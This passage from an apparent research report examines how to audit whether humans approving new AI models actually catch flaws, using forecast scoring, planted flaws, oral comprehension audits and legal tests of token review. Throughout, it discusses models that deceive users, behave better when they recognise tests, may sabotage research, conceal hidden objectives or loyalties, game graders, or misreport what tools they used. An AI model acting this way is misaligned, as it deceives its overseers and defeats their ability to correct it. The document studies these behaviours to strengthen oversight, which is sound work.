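But the whole shortfall comes from the question on reward gaming. On the other three, the reviewers and the baseline have the same total error. If the successor had gamed the reward on more than 5% of tasks, the reviewers would have scored 0.075 against the baseline's 0.1575, and their skill would have been about +0.5. Four questions are far too few, because a single outcome can change the score from very poor to good.

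The number of questions needed depends on how much the reviewers disagree with the baseline. Suppose every question is like the one on reward gaming, and the reviewers' forecast of 0.6 is the true probability. Their advantage over a baseline of 0.3 would be distinguishable from luck, by two standard errors, after about 43 independent questions. If the baseline were 0.5, it would take nearly 400. Questions about the same model are not independent, because one surprise in training can change many answers at once.

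### When the predecessor is too easy to beat

For predictions of capabilities, extending the recent trend is a fairer baseline than assuming the successor will match its predecessor, which almost anyone can beat. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, predicted the best AI scores at the end of 2025. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by about 10 points on average. Assuming no change would have missed by 30 to 40 points, depending on the starting figures used.

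Respondents to the same survey forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for weapons of mass destruction, and all three ratings went up. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26. Their skill is 0.74 against a baseline of no change, but slightly below zero against a baseline of 50% for each rating. A skill score is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor names the baseline.

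The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) in a 2022 tournament greatly underestimated how well language models would do on several benchmarks. Chan points out that underestimating a model's capabilities may do more harm than overestimating them. But penalising only underestimates would encourage reviewers to predict danger every time, so Chan suggests judging the reasoning behind each forecast too.

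### What people failed to foresee

No published study seems to have scored the predictions of the people who approve successors, so the evidence comes from related tasks. The best-known surprise is *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues described in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which it wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then became deceptive, gave malicious advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans recalled that the team had asked people to predict the outcome of such an experiment without telling them the result, and that those people did not expect it.

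Evans calls this "a little survey", and the team ran it because they already had a surprising result. Researchers rarely poll their colleagues about training that went as planned. The survey is good evidence that large surprises happen, but not of how often they happen.

Evans also describes a case closer to an approval gate, in which Anthropic had trained models to answer even harmful requests so that it could measure dangerous abilities without safeguards interfering. The models turned out to have some unintended malicious tendencies, and staff were already using them to develop the next generation. Similarly, according to *Section 4a* of a wiki on Claude Mythos Preview's safety report, the 24-hour review before the model's wide internal use found no coherent misaligned goals but missed the most concerning behaviours, which were discovered only during monitored use.

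Researchers are not much better at predicting ordinary experiments. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that safety researchers' forecasts of experimental results were fully correct only 39.8% of the time.

Model behaviour can still be predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that when training gives a model a trait such as sycophancy in one domain, the trait's spread to other domains often follows a regular pattern. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models to show each of 24 traits in turn and measured how the other traits changed. Some effects were the opposite of what one would expect. For example, training a model to be more cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful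 requests. Yet the results from two of the models predicted those from the third fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would be perfect agreement).

Intuition is a poor guide to the side effects of training, and records of similar models are a much better one. Reviewers who study how earlier successors turned out should be able to predict a new one's behavior better than those who go by what seems plausible.

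### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

The most careful published test of forecasts for a new model is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The team took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted how often the new model misbehaved in these replies, and the team used the counts as forecasts of how often it would misbehave in public use.

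For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their forecasts scored better than the predecessor's rates for 11 of the 20, and there is a 41% chance of getting a result at least that good by tossing a coin for each. On average, the forecasts scored slightly worse. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories, so the predecessor's rates were hard to improve on.

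The simulation was more accurate than a prediction of "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is encouraging, since reviewers most need to know about those changes. But the comparison favors the simulation, because selecting categories that changed excludes most of those in which "no change" was right.

The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. If an auditor scored each reply separately, this miss would worsen the Brier score by only 0.03%, because both probabilities are close to zero. Williams and colleagues used a logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters for calling something nearly impossible when it happens, and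 the same miss worsens that score by about 23%. Auditors who prefer the Brier score can instead ask whether the rate will exceed, say, 10 per 100,000.

The project also shows why sealing matters. The team registered forecasts before the release in March 2026, then improved the method and registered new ones on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found a copying error in the baseline, which listed the predecessor's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. With the error corrected, the method did slightly worse than the baseline on average, instead of slightly better. Outsiders can see this difference because the team published the results for all three versions. An auditor should seal the baseline along with the forecasts, and have a second person check it.

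OpenAI has started to use the simulation before releases, according to its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average when they used a public collection of old chats, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's private data. An outside auditor who can query the candidate could therefore make rough forecasts independently.

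However, the simulation measures a model that already exists, and people can run the simulation without understanding the model. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show whether reviewers can predict the model's behaviour. It does give them a harder baseline to beat than the predecessor, and if they can't beat it, their judgement adds little to what the company already knows from the simulation.

### When the model recognises the test

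A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in real use. Test results then become easier to predict, but the predictions are less useful. Suppose a successor deceives users in 0.5% of test conversations and 5% of real ones, and a reviewer gave a 90% chance that the rate would stay below 1%. The reviewer's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.01 if the forecast is judged on the tests and 0.81 if it is judged on real use.

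Models can recognise most tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, and it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It also mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of its reasoning on such tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model acts differently in it, but in the alignment tests, recognition more often seemed to affect the model's decisions.

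Simulated conversations reduce the problem. On all three measures, the rates of test recognition in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. At least some forecasts should therefore concern simulated or real use, even if they can't be scored until after release. A late score can't help with the model it concerns, but it can help decide how far to trust the same reviewers at the next gate. An auditor should also compare how well reviewers predict behavior in tests and in real use. Reviewers who predict tests well and real use badly may understand the tests much better than they understand the model.

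Rare behaviour is hard to check by any of these methods. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The UK government's AI Security Institute found no research sabotage in its tests of three Anthropic models, but warned that sophisticated models might sabotage research only when confident of success. A reviewer who had forecast zero sabotage in those tests would have had a perfect score even if the models had held back only because they weren't confident of succeeding.

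### What a good or bad score means

Reviewers can forecast a model's behaviour well without understanding what causes it. Someone who copies last year's figures will often be right until training changes in an important way. *When can we trust model evaluations?* makes a related argument about testing, that people probably need to understand a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour to judge whether it is aligned. An oral examination would help show whether reviewers understand the model or are only extrapolating from past results.

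Reviewers can predict a successor's behavior accurately and still approve a harmful model. For example, they might correctly forecast that it will deceive users in a fifth of conversations, then approve it anyway. Their skill at forecasting would not have made the approval process any better. Each reviewer should therefore write down, before the results arrive, which results would justify a refusal. An auditor can then check whether the reviewers who got such a result did refuse.

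Forecasts can also be wrong in harmless ways. If a successor turns out more honest than reviewers expected, their forecasts were wrong, but they have no reason to reject it. Reviewers who forecast badly can still decide well by reading the results of good tests afterwards, so poor forecasting skill is most worrying when the tests are weak.

Chan acknowledges that a developer might do better to run more tests than to collect forecasts, and that forecast scores won't distinguish good reviewers from bad ones if nobody can predict models well. The first objection is strong for behaviour that tests can measure directly, but weaker for behaviour in untested situations, where a company has to rely on people to generalise. If it turned out that nobody can predict models well, that would be worth knowing, because a company could no longer cite its reviewers' expertise as a reason to trust an approval.

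### Forecasts made with AI help

Reviewers will probably want to ask an AI for its forecast. The case for allowing this is that they use AI in the rest of their work, and an approval gate should have the most accurate forecasts available. AI models also forecast well in general. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that they had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. Dominus (2026) objects in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested there did worse on market questions than the market price they had been given, and that none clearly beat it. Even if that is right, an AI that matches the best human forecasters would be useful to most reviewers.

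The argument against letting reviewers use AI is that the score would then measure the AI's skill. A reviewer who pastes in a model's answers could score very well without knowing what the successor will do. The AI may also be bad at this task. Hunter and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts of how traits would spread had a rank correlation of at most 0.35 with the results, about half that of copying the results from other models. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), AI agents gave ranges for the scores their own code would get. The real score fell inside the range only 32% to 61% of the time, and most of the misses were too optimistic.

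Asking the successor about itself seems no better. The three models that Hunter and colleagues trained predicted the direction of their own changes with 60% accuracy, compared with 64% for Claude. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that language models' descriptions of themselves are generic, and that training a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour. A model trying to pass might deliberately mislead the reviewers, or make a reassuring forecast come true by behaving as predicted during tests, so neither the successor nor its predecessor should have access to the sealed forecasts.

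Reviewers should forecast the successor's behavior twice, first alone and then with whatever AI tools they normally use. The company can base its decision on the AI-assisted forecasts if those have been more accurate, but the unaided forecasts are the ones to use for judging whether human approval has become empty. If the AI-assisted forecasts are much better and reviewers almost always adopt the AI's numbers, any ability the approval process still has to tell sound successors from flawed ones comes from the AI.

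## Testing the reviewers directly with planted flaws and oral examinations

An auditor looking at records of past approvals seldom knows which of the approved successors were flawed. Planting a known flaw in a file avoids this problem, because reviewers who approve the file have made a mistake, and the auditor can count such mistakes within weeks. An oral examination tests whether the people responsible for a model understand what they built.

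### How to plant a flaw

1. The auditor chooses several types of flaw, each serious enough that a competent reviewer who noticed it would object. For example, a safety test might have run on an older version of the model, a scoring script might count crashed runs as passes, or a summary might give a rate of deception ten times lower than the logs behind it.
2. Someone outside the review team inserts the flaws into copies of the review files and lodges a dated list of the changes with a third party.
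3. The reviewers know that the developer runs such tests, but neither they nor the people who rule on their objections know when, or which files contain a flaw.
4. The auditor counts a catch when a reviewer identifies the flaw and objects because of it. Flaws that a reviewer noticed but dismissed as harmless need a separate count, because more reading time would not have helped.
5. The auditor restores the original files and tells the reviewers what they caught and missed. Nobody signs the real approval until a comparison with the originals shows that every planted flaw is gone.

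Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted flaws. Their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. That range covers both poor and good reviewing, and halving its width would take about four times as many flaws. A developer with four successors a year has only four files to plant flaws in, but each file contains many separate reports. If each file has 100 reports, planting 20 flaws in separate reports would affect 5% of the year's reports.

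A reviewer who objected to everything would catch every flaw, so the auditor must also count false alarms. If reviewers wrongly object to 2 of 40 sound reports, they approve 95% of sound reports and 40% of flawed ones. D, the difference between the two approval rates, is 0.55. Even if the catch rate were at the bottom of the interval, D would be about 0.3, so the review would not be empty for these types of flaw.

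The same test can show whether objections have any effect. If the auditor waits a day before revealing that a flaw was planted, the objection has time to reach whoever makes the decision. The auditor can then see whether that person holds the model back, asks for an explanation or goes ahead.

### Rare flaws are easier to miss

Airport security already tests its staff this way. A system called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and a screener who spots it gets an immediate message that it was a test. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many countries require the system, but some of the images look unrealistic. Screeners might then learn to recognise the projection instead of the weapon. A planted paragraph in a safety report would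 have the same problem if its style differed from the rest.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. It also cites research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that did not. Outsiders can't check how well the system works today because the performance data are classified.

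How often planted flaws appear affects what share of them reviewers find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for particular objects missed 7% of them when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes a study in which radiologists read 100 breast scans, half of them showing cancer. The researchers also slipped the same 100 cases into the hospital's normal workload over many months, where cancer was rare because only three or four in every thousand women screened in North America have it. In their normal work, the radiologists missed about 30% of the test cancers, more than double the share they missed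 when half the scans showed cancer.

An auditor who gathers reviewers for a special session, with flaws in half the files, will therefore probably overestimate how well they catch flaws in ordinary work. Going by the radiologists' figures, such a session would give a catch rate above 85% when the rate in ordinary work was about 70%. Planting occasional flaws in real review files is better, though it takes longer.

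Planting flaws can also make reviewers better at finding flaws, but only the kinds that are planted. Becker and colleagues had students search for two rare letters, T and O, among similar shapes. When all the planted targets were the same letter, the students found more of the real targets with that letter but no more of the other. In a later experiment, one letter made up 80% of the planted targets. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other went from 66.9% to 69.9%, a change that could easily be chance. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they expected.

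If a catch rate rises over several rounds, reviewers may just have learned which flaws the auditor tends to plant. An auditor who always plants scoring errors could train reviewers to find scoring errors without making them any better at noticing deception. Each round should include at least one new type of flaw, with its own catch rate, because an average across types can hide low catch rates for some of them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 banned items. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of the 30 rarest.

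*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried for the rarity effect, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that after airport screeners saw a set full of banned objects, they kept detecting them better even when such objects became rare again. A developer could give reviewers a similar practice session just before they open a real file. A second reviewer may help as much, though, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen.

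It is unclear how far this applies to approving successors. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention, which seems less likely when a reviewer is discussing a major decision with colleagues. But much of the work behind that decision is reading hundreds of pages or logs in which nearly everything is fine, which is fairly similar to baggage screening.

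### Planting the flaw in the model

Flaws planted in a file test only whether reviewers read it properly. To test whether the developer would discover a flaw that nobody has written down, an auditor can train a model to have a hidden flaw and see whether people find it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective: satisfying the automated graders used in training, even where it could identify their preferences as mistaken. Four teams that did not know the objective had three days to find it, and three succeeded. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies.

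This suggests access matters a great deal, but four teams is a very small sample. If one team was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one in four chance it would be the team with the least access.

In a larger follow-up, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The models had also learned not to confess when asked. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, questioned each one and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

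| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus the best tool, in which a second model wrote varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Conversation plus a tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Tools for examining a model's internals helped somewhat with the easier models but did worse overall than good prompting. This doesn't contradict the 2025 result, because none of the tools let the agent search the training data. The best tool exposed over 80% of the hidden behaviours in models trained on written descriptions of them, but helped much less with models trained on examples. Training on descriptions was inspired by the 2025 exercise, so the teams of 2025 may have had a fairly easy target.

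Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, couldn't distinguish the evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion. Human reviewers could have the same problems, so an auditor should test them together with their tools. The models are public, so reviewers can practice on them, but a real test needs a flaw that reviewers can't look up. The developer also has to keep the flawed model away from its other systems and delete it afterwards.

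### Seven conditions for a competent review

An auditor can't tell from a low catch rate alone why reviewers missed the planted flaws. Ghanem lists seven conditions that human reviewers of AI systems need, each with an indicator an auditor can check. The list comes from software security but applies to approving AI successors with little change.

| Condition | What it requires | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
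| Competence | Reviewers can do the task without AI and practise regularly | Catch rate on planted flaws without AI |
| Time | Reviewers have longer than a competent review takes | Median review time compared with the time available, and the size of the backlog |
| Information | Reviewers see the evidence, where it came from and how uncertain the AI is | Decision records with missing entries |
| Judgement before verdict | Reviewers record a view before they see the AI's recommendation | Share of decisions with such a record, and how often reviewers disagree with the AI |
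| Vigilance | Reviewers encounter planted flaws and varying reliability | Catch rate over time, and how often reviewers overrule the AI compared with how often it errs |
| Organisational independence | Reviewers don't belong to the team that builds or runs the model | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest |
| Authority to halt | Reviewers can stop the process before harm occurs | Time taken to stop it in drills |

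The indicators are most useful together. If reviewers catch 70% of planted flaws without AI but 40% after reading an AI's summary, they are competent but defer too much to the AI. If they catch 40% either way, the cause is more likely a lack of time or skill, and reviewers' logs can help distinguish the two.

The halt drill would probably reveal the most at a company that already uses a successor internally. A reviewer would order a stop without warning, and the auditor would measure the time until the last agent running on the model had shut down. If that took three days, the company would learn that its reviewers could not stop the model quickly, regardless of its written policy.

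Ghanem doesn't set levels for the indicators and hasn't tested the framework as a whole. One of its untested predictions is that people who see a machine's verdict first will miss more of that machine's errors. A 2023 experiment by Neil Perry and colleagues indirectly supports this. People with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

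### When reviewers share the builder's blind spots

Planted flaws can give a misleadingly high catch rate if they differ from the flaws that the builder (the AI system that did the work) makes. The *coincident-failure ratio*, Ghanem's measure of the blind spots that reviewers share with the builder, shows how large this effect is. It is 2 if reviewers miss 30% of independently planted flaws but 60% of the builder's own. Suppose 10% of the builder's reports contain a flaw. If the builder's mistakes and the reviewers' were independent, 3% of all reports would be flawed and get through (0.1 × 0.3), but 6% do (0.1 × 0.6).

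In general, let *b* be the chance that the builder makes a flaw in a given piece of work, and *t* the chance that the reviewer would miss it. Both vary from one piece to another, and

share of work with a missed flaw = average *b* × average *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive when the builder tends to make mistakes where reviewers tend to overlook them. In the example it is 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03.

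Reviewers may miss the builder's own flaws twice as often as planted ones even if they don't think like the builder. Suppose half of the work is easy and half is hard. The builder puts flaws into 20% of the hard half and none of the easy half, and reviewers miss 60% of flaws in the hard half and none in the easy half. If the auditor spreads planted flaws evenly over both halves, reviewers miss 30% of them but 60% of the builder's own, simply because the builder and the reviewers both do worse on hard work. The auditor should therefore plant flaws of about the same difficulty as the builder's.

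Even so, the ratio is likely to be high for review tools from the model family that built the successor, because a related model will often miss the same errors the builder missed. Ghanem cites work by Shashwat Goel and colleagues in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable, and models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

Buying a review tool from another company helps only partly, because companies train their models on much of the same public data. In a 2026 study by Rodrigo Pato Nogueira and colleagues, programs written by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. Conventional software checks don't share a language model's tendencies, but they cover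 only the properties someone wrote them to check.

A high ratio is no reason to abandon a tool that helps reviewers. Suppose reviewers miss half of both kinds of flaw without the tool, and with it miss 20% of independent flaws and 40% of the builder's. The ratio rises from 1 to 2 even though reviewers catch more of both. But an auditor who planted only independent flaws would report a catch rate of 80%, when reviewers catch only 60% of the flaws the successor is likely to have.

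To estimate the ratio, an auditor needs a collection of the builder's real flaws. Defects found after earlier approvals are a good source, but they leave out flaws that everybody has missed, so the true ratio could be higher. The collection also has to be fairly large. With 20 flaws of each kind, an observed ratio of 2 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.3, which doesn't rule out independence. With 50 of each, the interval is about 1.2 to 3.2. Ghanem recommends keeping the test flaws secret and measuring again whenever the builder or the review tool changes.

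### How a comprehension audit works

Reviewers can catch planted flaws by reading closely, even if they don't know how the model was developed. Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit that tests this knowledge by orally examining the people who did the work. Those people may not always have it. In randomised experiments that Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

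The audit covers one *contribution*, a piece of research with its own purpose, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results answers for all of it, however much AI did. Embedded auditors follow the developer's research and choose some contributions for their importance, some because of warning signs such as a fall in review comments, and some at random. They study the code, the results and the decision records without telling the team.

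The auditors tell the team about the audit only when they are ready to schedule a meeting, and they must hold it before anyone has time to fill gaps in their knowledge. The meeting lasts about ninety minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Contributors may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or answer questions, and they must point out anything they learned only after finishing the work. Different people may answer different questions, but someone present must be able to explain each important aspect of the work.

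| Required depth | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, and the process the team followed |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour |

A team can pass, pass conditionally with a deadline for filling the gaps, or fail. A single critical gap is enough to fail. The developer must then pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including internal use, until auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions normally stay in force during the appeal.

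The proposal uses an invented case to show what the meeting adds. A team has built a system that scores versions of a model and automatically promotes the best. The team lead describes the design well and says that the system excludes runs that stop early. A colleague who is asked to show where the code does this finds that it instead gives those runs the median score for every missing result. Nobody knows whether an unfinished run has ever won. The team fails, although colleagues had reviewed every change to the code and the review times were normal.

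In a second invented case, an engineer repeats a test after an odd result, reports only the second run and can't justify leaving out the first. The team passes, because the engineer understands what happened and the audit doesn't penalise errors of scientific judgement. That rule is reasonable for measuring understanding, but it makes a pass weak evidence that the test results are reliable enough to approve a model.

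Comprehension audits examine contributors, who often aren't the people who sign. For an approval gate, the auditors could choose contributions the approval depends on, such as the main safety tests, and ask the signatories what they relied on and what would have made them refuse. A chief executive can't be expected to explain the code but should be able to answer those questions.

### How many audits are enough

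If a share *f* of contributions would fail, *n* randomly chosen audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits needed:

| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Auditing 17 contributions in a quarter would almost certainly expose a developer whose staff fail to understand 25% of their work. If only 5% of contributions would fail, 17 audits would miss the problem 42% of the time, and auditors would need 90 to be nearly certain of finding it. Passing all 17 rules out a failure rate above about 16% at the usual 5% significance level, but there could still be a lot of work that nobody understands. Auditors can improve their chances of finding failures by also choosing contributions that look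 risky, but they should report those results separately because they exaggerate the overall failure rate.

Nobody has yet piloted a comprehension audit at a frontier developer. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month trial of 22 audits without binding consequences, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately, and one criterion for success would be that they agreed at least 90% of the time. But if the auditors found few gaps in understanding, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit was bad at finding gaps. One way to find out would be to include some people who had only read a summary of the contribution, without telling the auditors who they were, and check whether they passed.

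### Objections to oral examinations

Nobody fully understands large AI models, so everyone would fail a test that required full understanding. The depth tiers therefore require no more knowledge of a model's internals than the field has. But a team could then pass without knowing why its model deceives users, which may be what an approver most needs to know.

Teams might also cram or rehearse. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder. The proposal also forbids punishing individuals for a failure, so reviewers have less reason to bluff. But a failure still stops the team's release, so the whole team has a strong incentive to prepare.

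The ban on punishment is also meant to keep engineers from taking the blame for systems that management gave them no time to understand. The ban would need enforcement, since a manager can easily hold a delayed launch against someone without saying so.

Auditors who depend on the developer for money or access may be reluctant to fail anyone, and developers under competitive pressure may weaken the audits over time. Bodkin and colleagues' strongest remedy for both problems is a law requiring audits by outsiders the developer doesn't choose. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to admit embedded evaluators, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

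The most serious objection is that human understanding may become unnecessary if AI reviews AI-written work better than people can. Bodkin and colleagues reply that people should keep understanding the work until somebody shows that AI review is adequate. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that people who understand the work catch more flaws. A developer could test this by giving the same planted flaws to teams that passed an audit of their understanding and teams that failed. If the teams that passed caught no more flaws, the audit would be measuring something that makes little difference to the approval process.

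## Setting the levels that count as failure

Before a developer can use a catch rate of 60% to decide whether to stop a release, somebody has to decide what catch rate is good enough. Each measure needs a warning level, which triggers an investigation, and a failure level, at which the developer has to treat the gate as not working.

### Many metrics, no limits

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company has said at what level these figures would lead it to impose any limits. The figure that comes closest to measuring human understanding is the rate at which staff intervene in an agent's work. This rate is ambiguous, because people may intervene after reading the code and finding a mistake, or only because the program crashed.

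Developers set conditions for pausing, but these mostly concern the model, such as whether it has a dangerous ability. A developer could comply with all of them even if its reviewers had stopped reading what they approved.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest further measures of attention, such as how specific people's instructions to agents are and how long they inspect the output. They concede that these provide no "clear threshold" either, and would use them only to choose what to audit. They also suggest comparing the measures with the results of comprehension audits. If teams with few review comments fail audits much more often than others, the comment rate at which failures become common would be a reasonable warning level. But an auditor would need about 60 audits in each group to distinguish a failure rate of 30% from one of 10%, and the proposed trial has 22 in total.

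Some researchers doubt that any such limit can work. Bodkin and colleagues quote a participant in a survey of 25 AI researchers who thought that the more concrete a red line for automated research is, the less it has to do with the danger. This is a good objection to limits on, say, the share of code that AI writes. It is weaker against a limit on the catch rate, because missing serious planted flaws is almost exactly the failure we fear from reviewers.

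### A minimum of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum for any field in which people oversee AI. Their "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" is the least understanding a person needs in order to do three things:

- **Verify:** find errors and contradictions in the AI's output, even when it reads well.
- **Reconstruct:** rebuild the reasoning behind the output under time pressure, without an AI's summary.
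- **Recognise limits:** notice when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stop or escalate.

A person below this threshold can still approve things, but Lin and colleagues call the oversight empty. They hold that strength in one capacity can't make up for weakness in another. An auditor should therefore look at a reviewer's lowest score instead of the average. A reviewer who scores 90% on verifying, 90% on reconstructing and 15% on recognising limits averages 65%, but might well sign a file that is missing a major safety test.

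Lin and colleagues want to test these capacities without AI help. They suggest having software engineers diagnose planted bugs and trace the causes of past incidents. One symptom of failure is that engineers can debug only by handing the problem back to the AI. Reviewers of a successor could similarly have to find an error in a safety test, explain how its main result follows from the logs, and name the missing evidence that would stop them from signing.

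Lin and colleagues don't specify how many errors a reviewer may miss. They defend the threshold as "abstract by design", so that each field can fill in the details. That is reasonable for a general principle, but it lets a developer declare its reviewers above the threshold with little risk of contradiction. Bodkin and colleagues add that the framework has no guidance on applying the threshold at a leading AI developer and no audit process that could stop a release.

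Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses abruptly, because AI help hides the loss of understanding until something unusual happens. If they are right, the warning level should be well above the point of collapse, since little time will pass between the first symptoms and the failure. But they argue this from theory and earlier research and don't measure a collapse. If the decline is gradual, any exact level is partly a convention, like the pass mark in an exam. Either way, auditors should test reviewers on unusual cases, since the loss may not show on routine ones.

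A passing result should also expire. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires, so a reviewer who did well two models ago may not do well now.

### What the law treats as token review

For years, European regulators and courts have had to distinguish real human review from token review, though for decisions about people rather than AI models. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, generally bars companies from making decisions with serious effects on someone by automated means alone. Companies can avoid the ban by adding a human reviewer, so regulators and courts have to judge whether the reviewer does anything.

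The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, require human review to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A person who routinely applies the machine's result without actually influencing it doesn't count. These criteria are close to the two-part definition of a working gate, because competence and data bear on discrimination, and authority and influence bear on effect. Under the guidelines, companies should record the degree of human involvement and the stage at which it happens, so the evidence starts with the company's own account. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator AEPD, applies the same test.

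The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), likewise says that safeguards "cannot be token gestures". The ICO judges this by the individual review, in which the reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. At an approval gate, the closest equivalent to what that person adds is evidence from outside the developer, such as an independent evaluator's objections. To check for rubber-stamping, an auditor could sample approvals and ask what each reviewer had read besides the developer's summary.

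In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the European test to Uber's closure of four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that software flagged the drivers and two members of its risk team made the final decision. Internal rules called for a proper review, requiring those employees to examine facts beyond the software's findings.

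The court rejected this defence for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that Uber had given these drivers a chance to respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the court had no examples or counts of cases in which the team had talked to a driver before deciding. Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear either, according to TaxiPoint. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The lower court had ruled the other way on this point, according to Fountain Court Chambers, so judges can disagree about whether a review is real.

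Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and in this case the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened. This was a low standard, because an interview doesn't prove that anyone thought carefully about the case.

The court found only that Uber had not shown its reviewers were careful, not that they were careless. An approval gate could be judged the same way, with missing records counting against the developer. This would occasionally fail a good gate with bad paperwork, but the developer could easily fix that and would no longer gain anything by keeping poor records. Developers might cite trade secrets to withhold records, but the court did not accept that excuse from Uber for information needed to explain the company's decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

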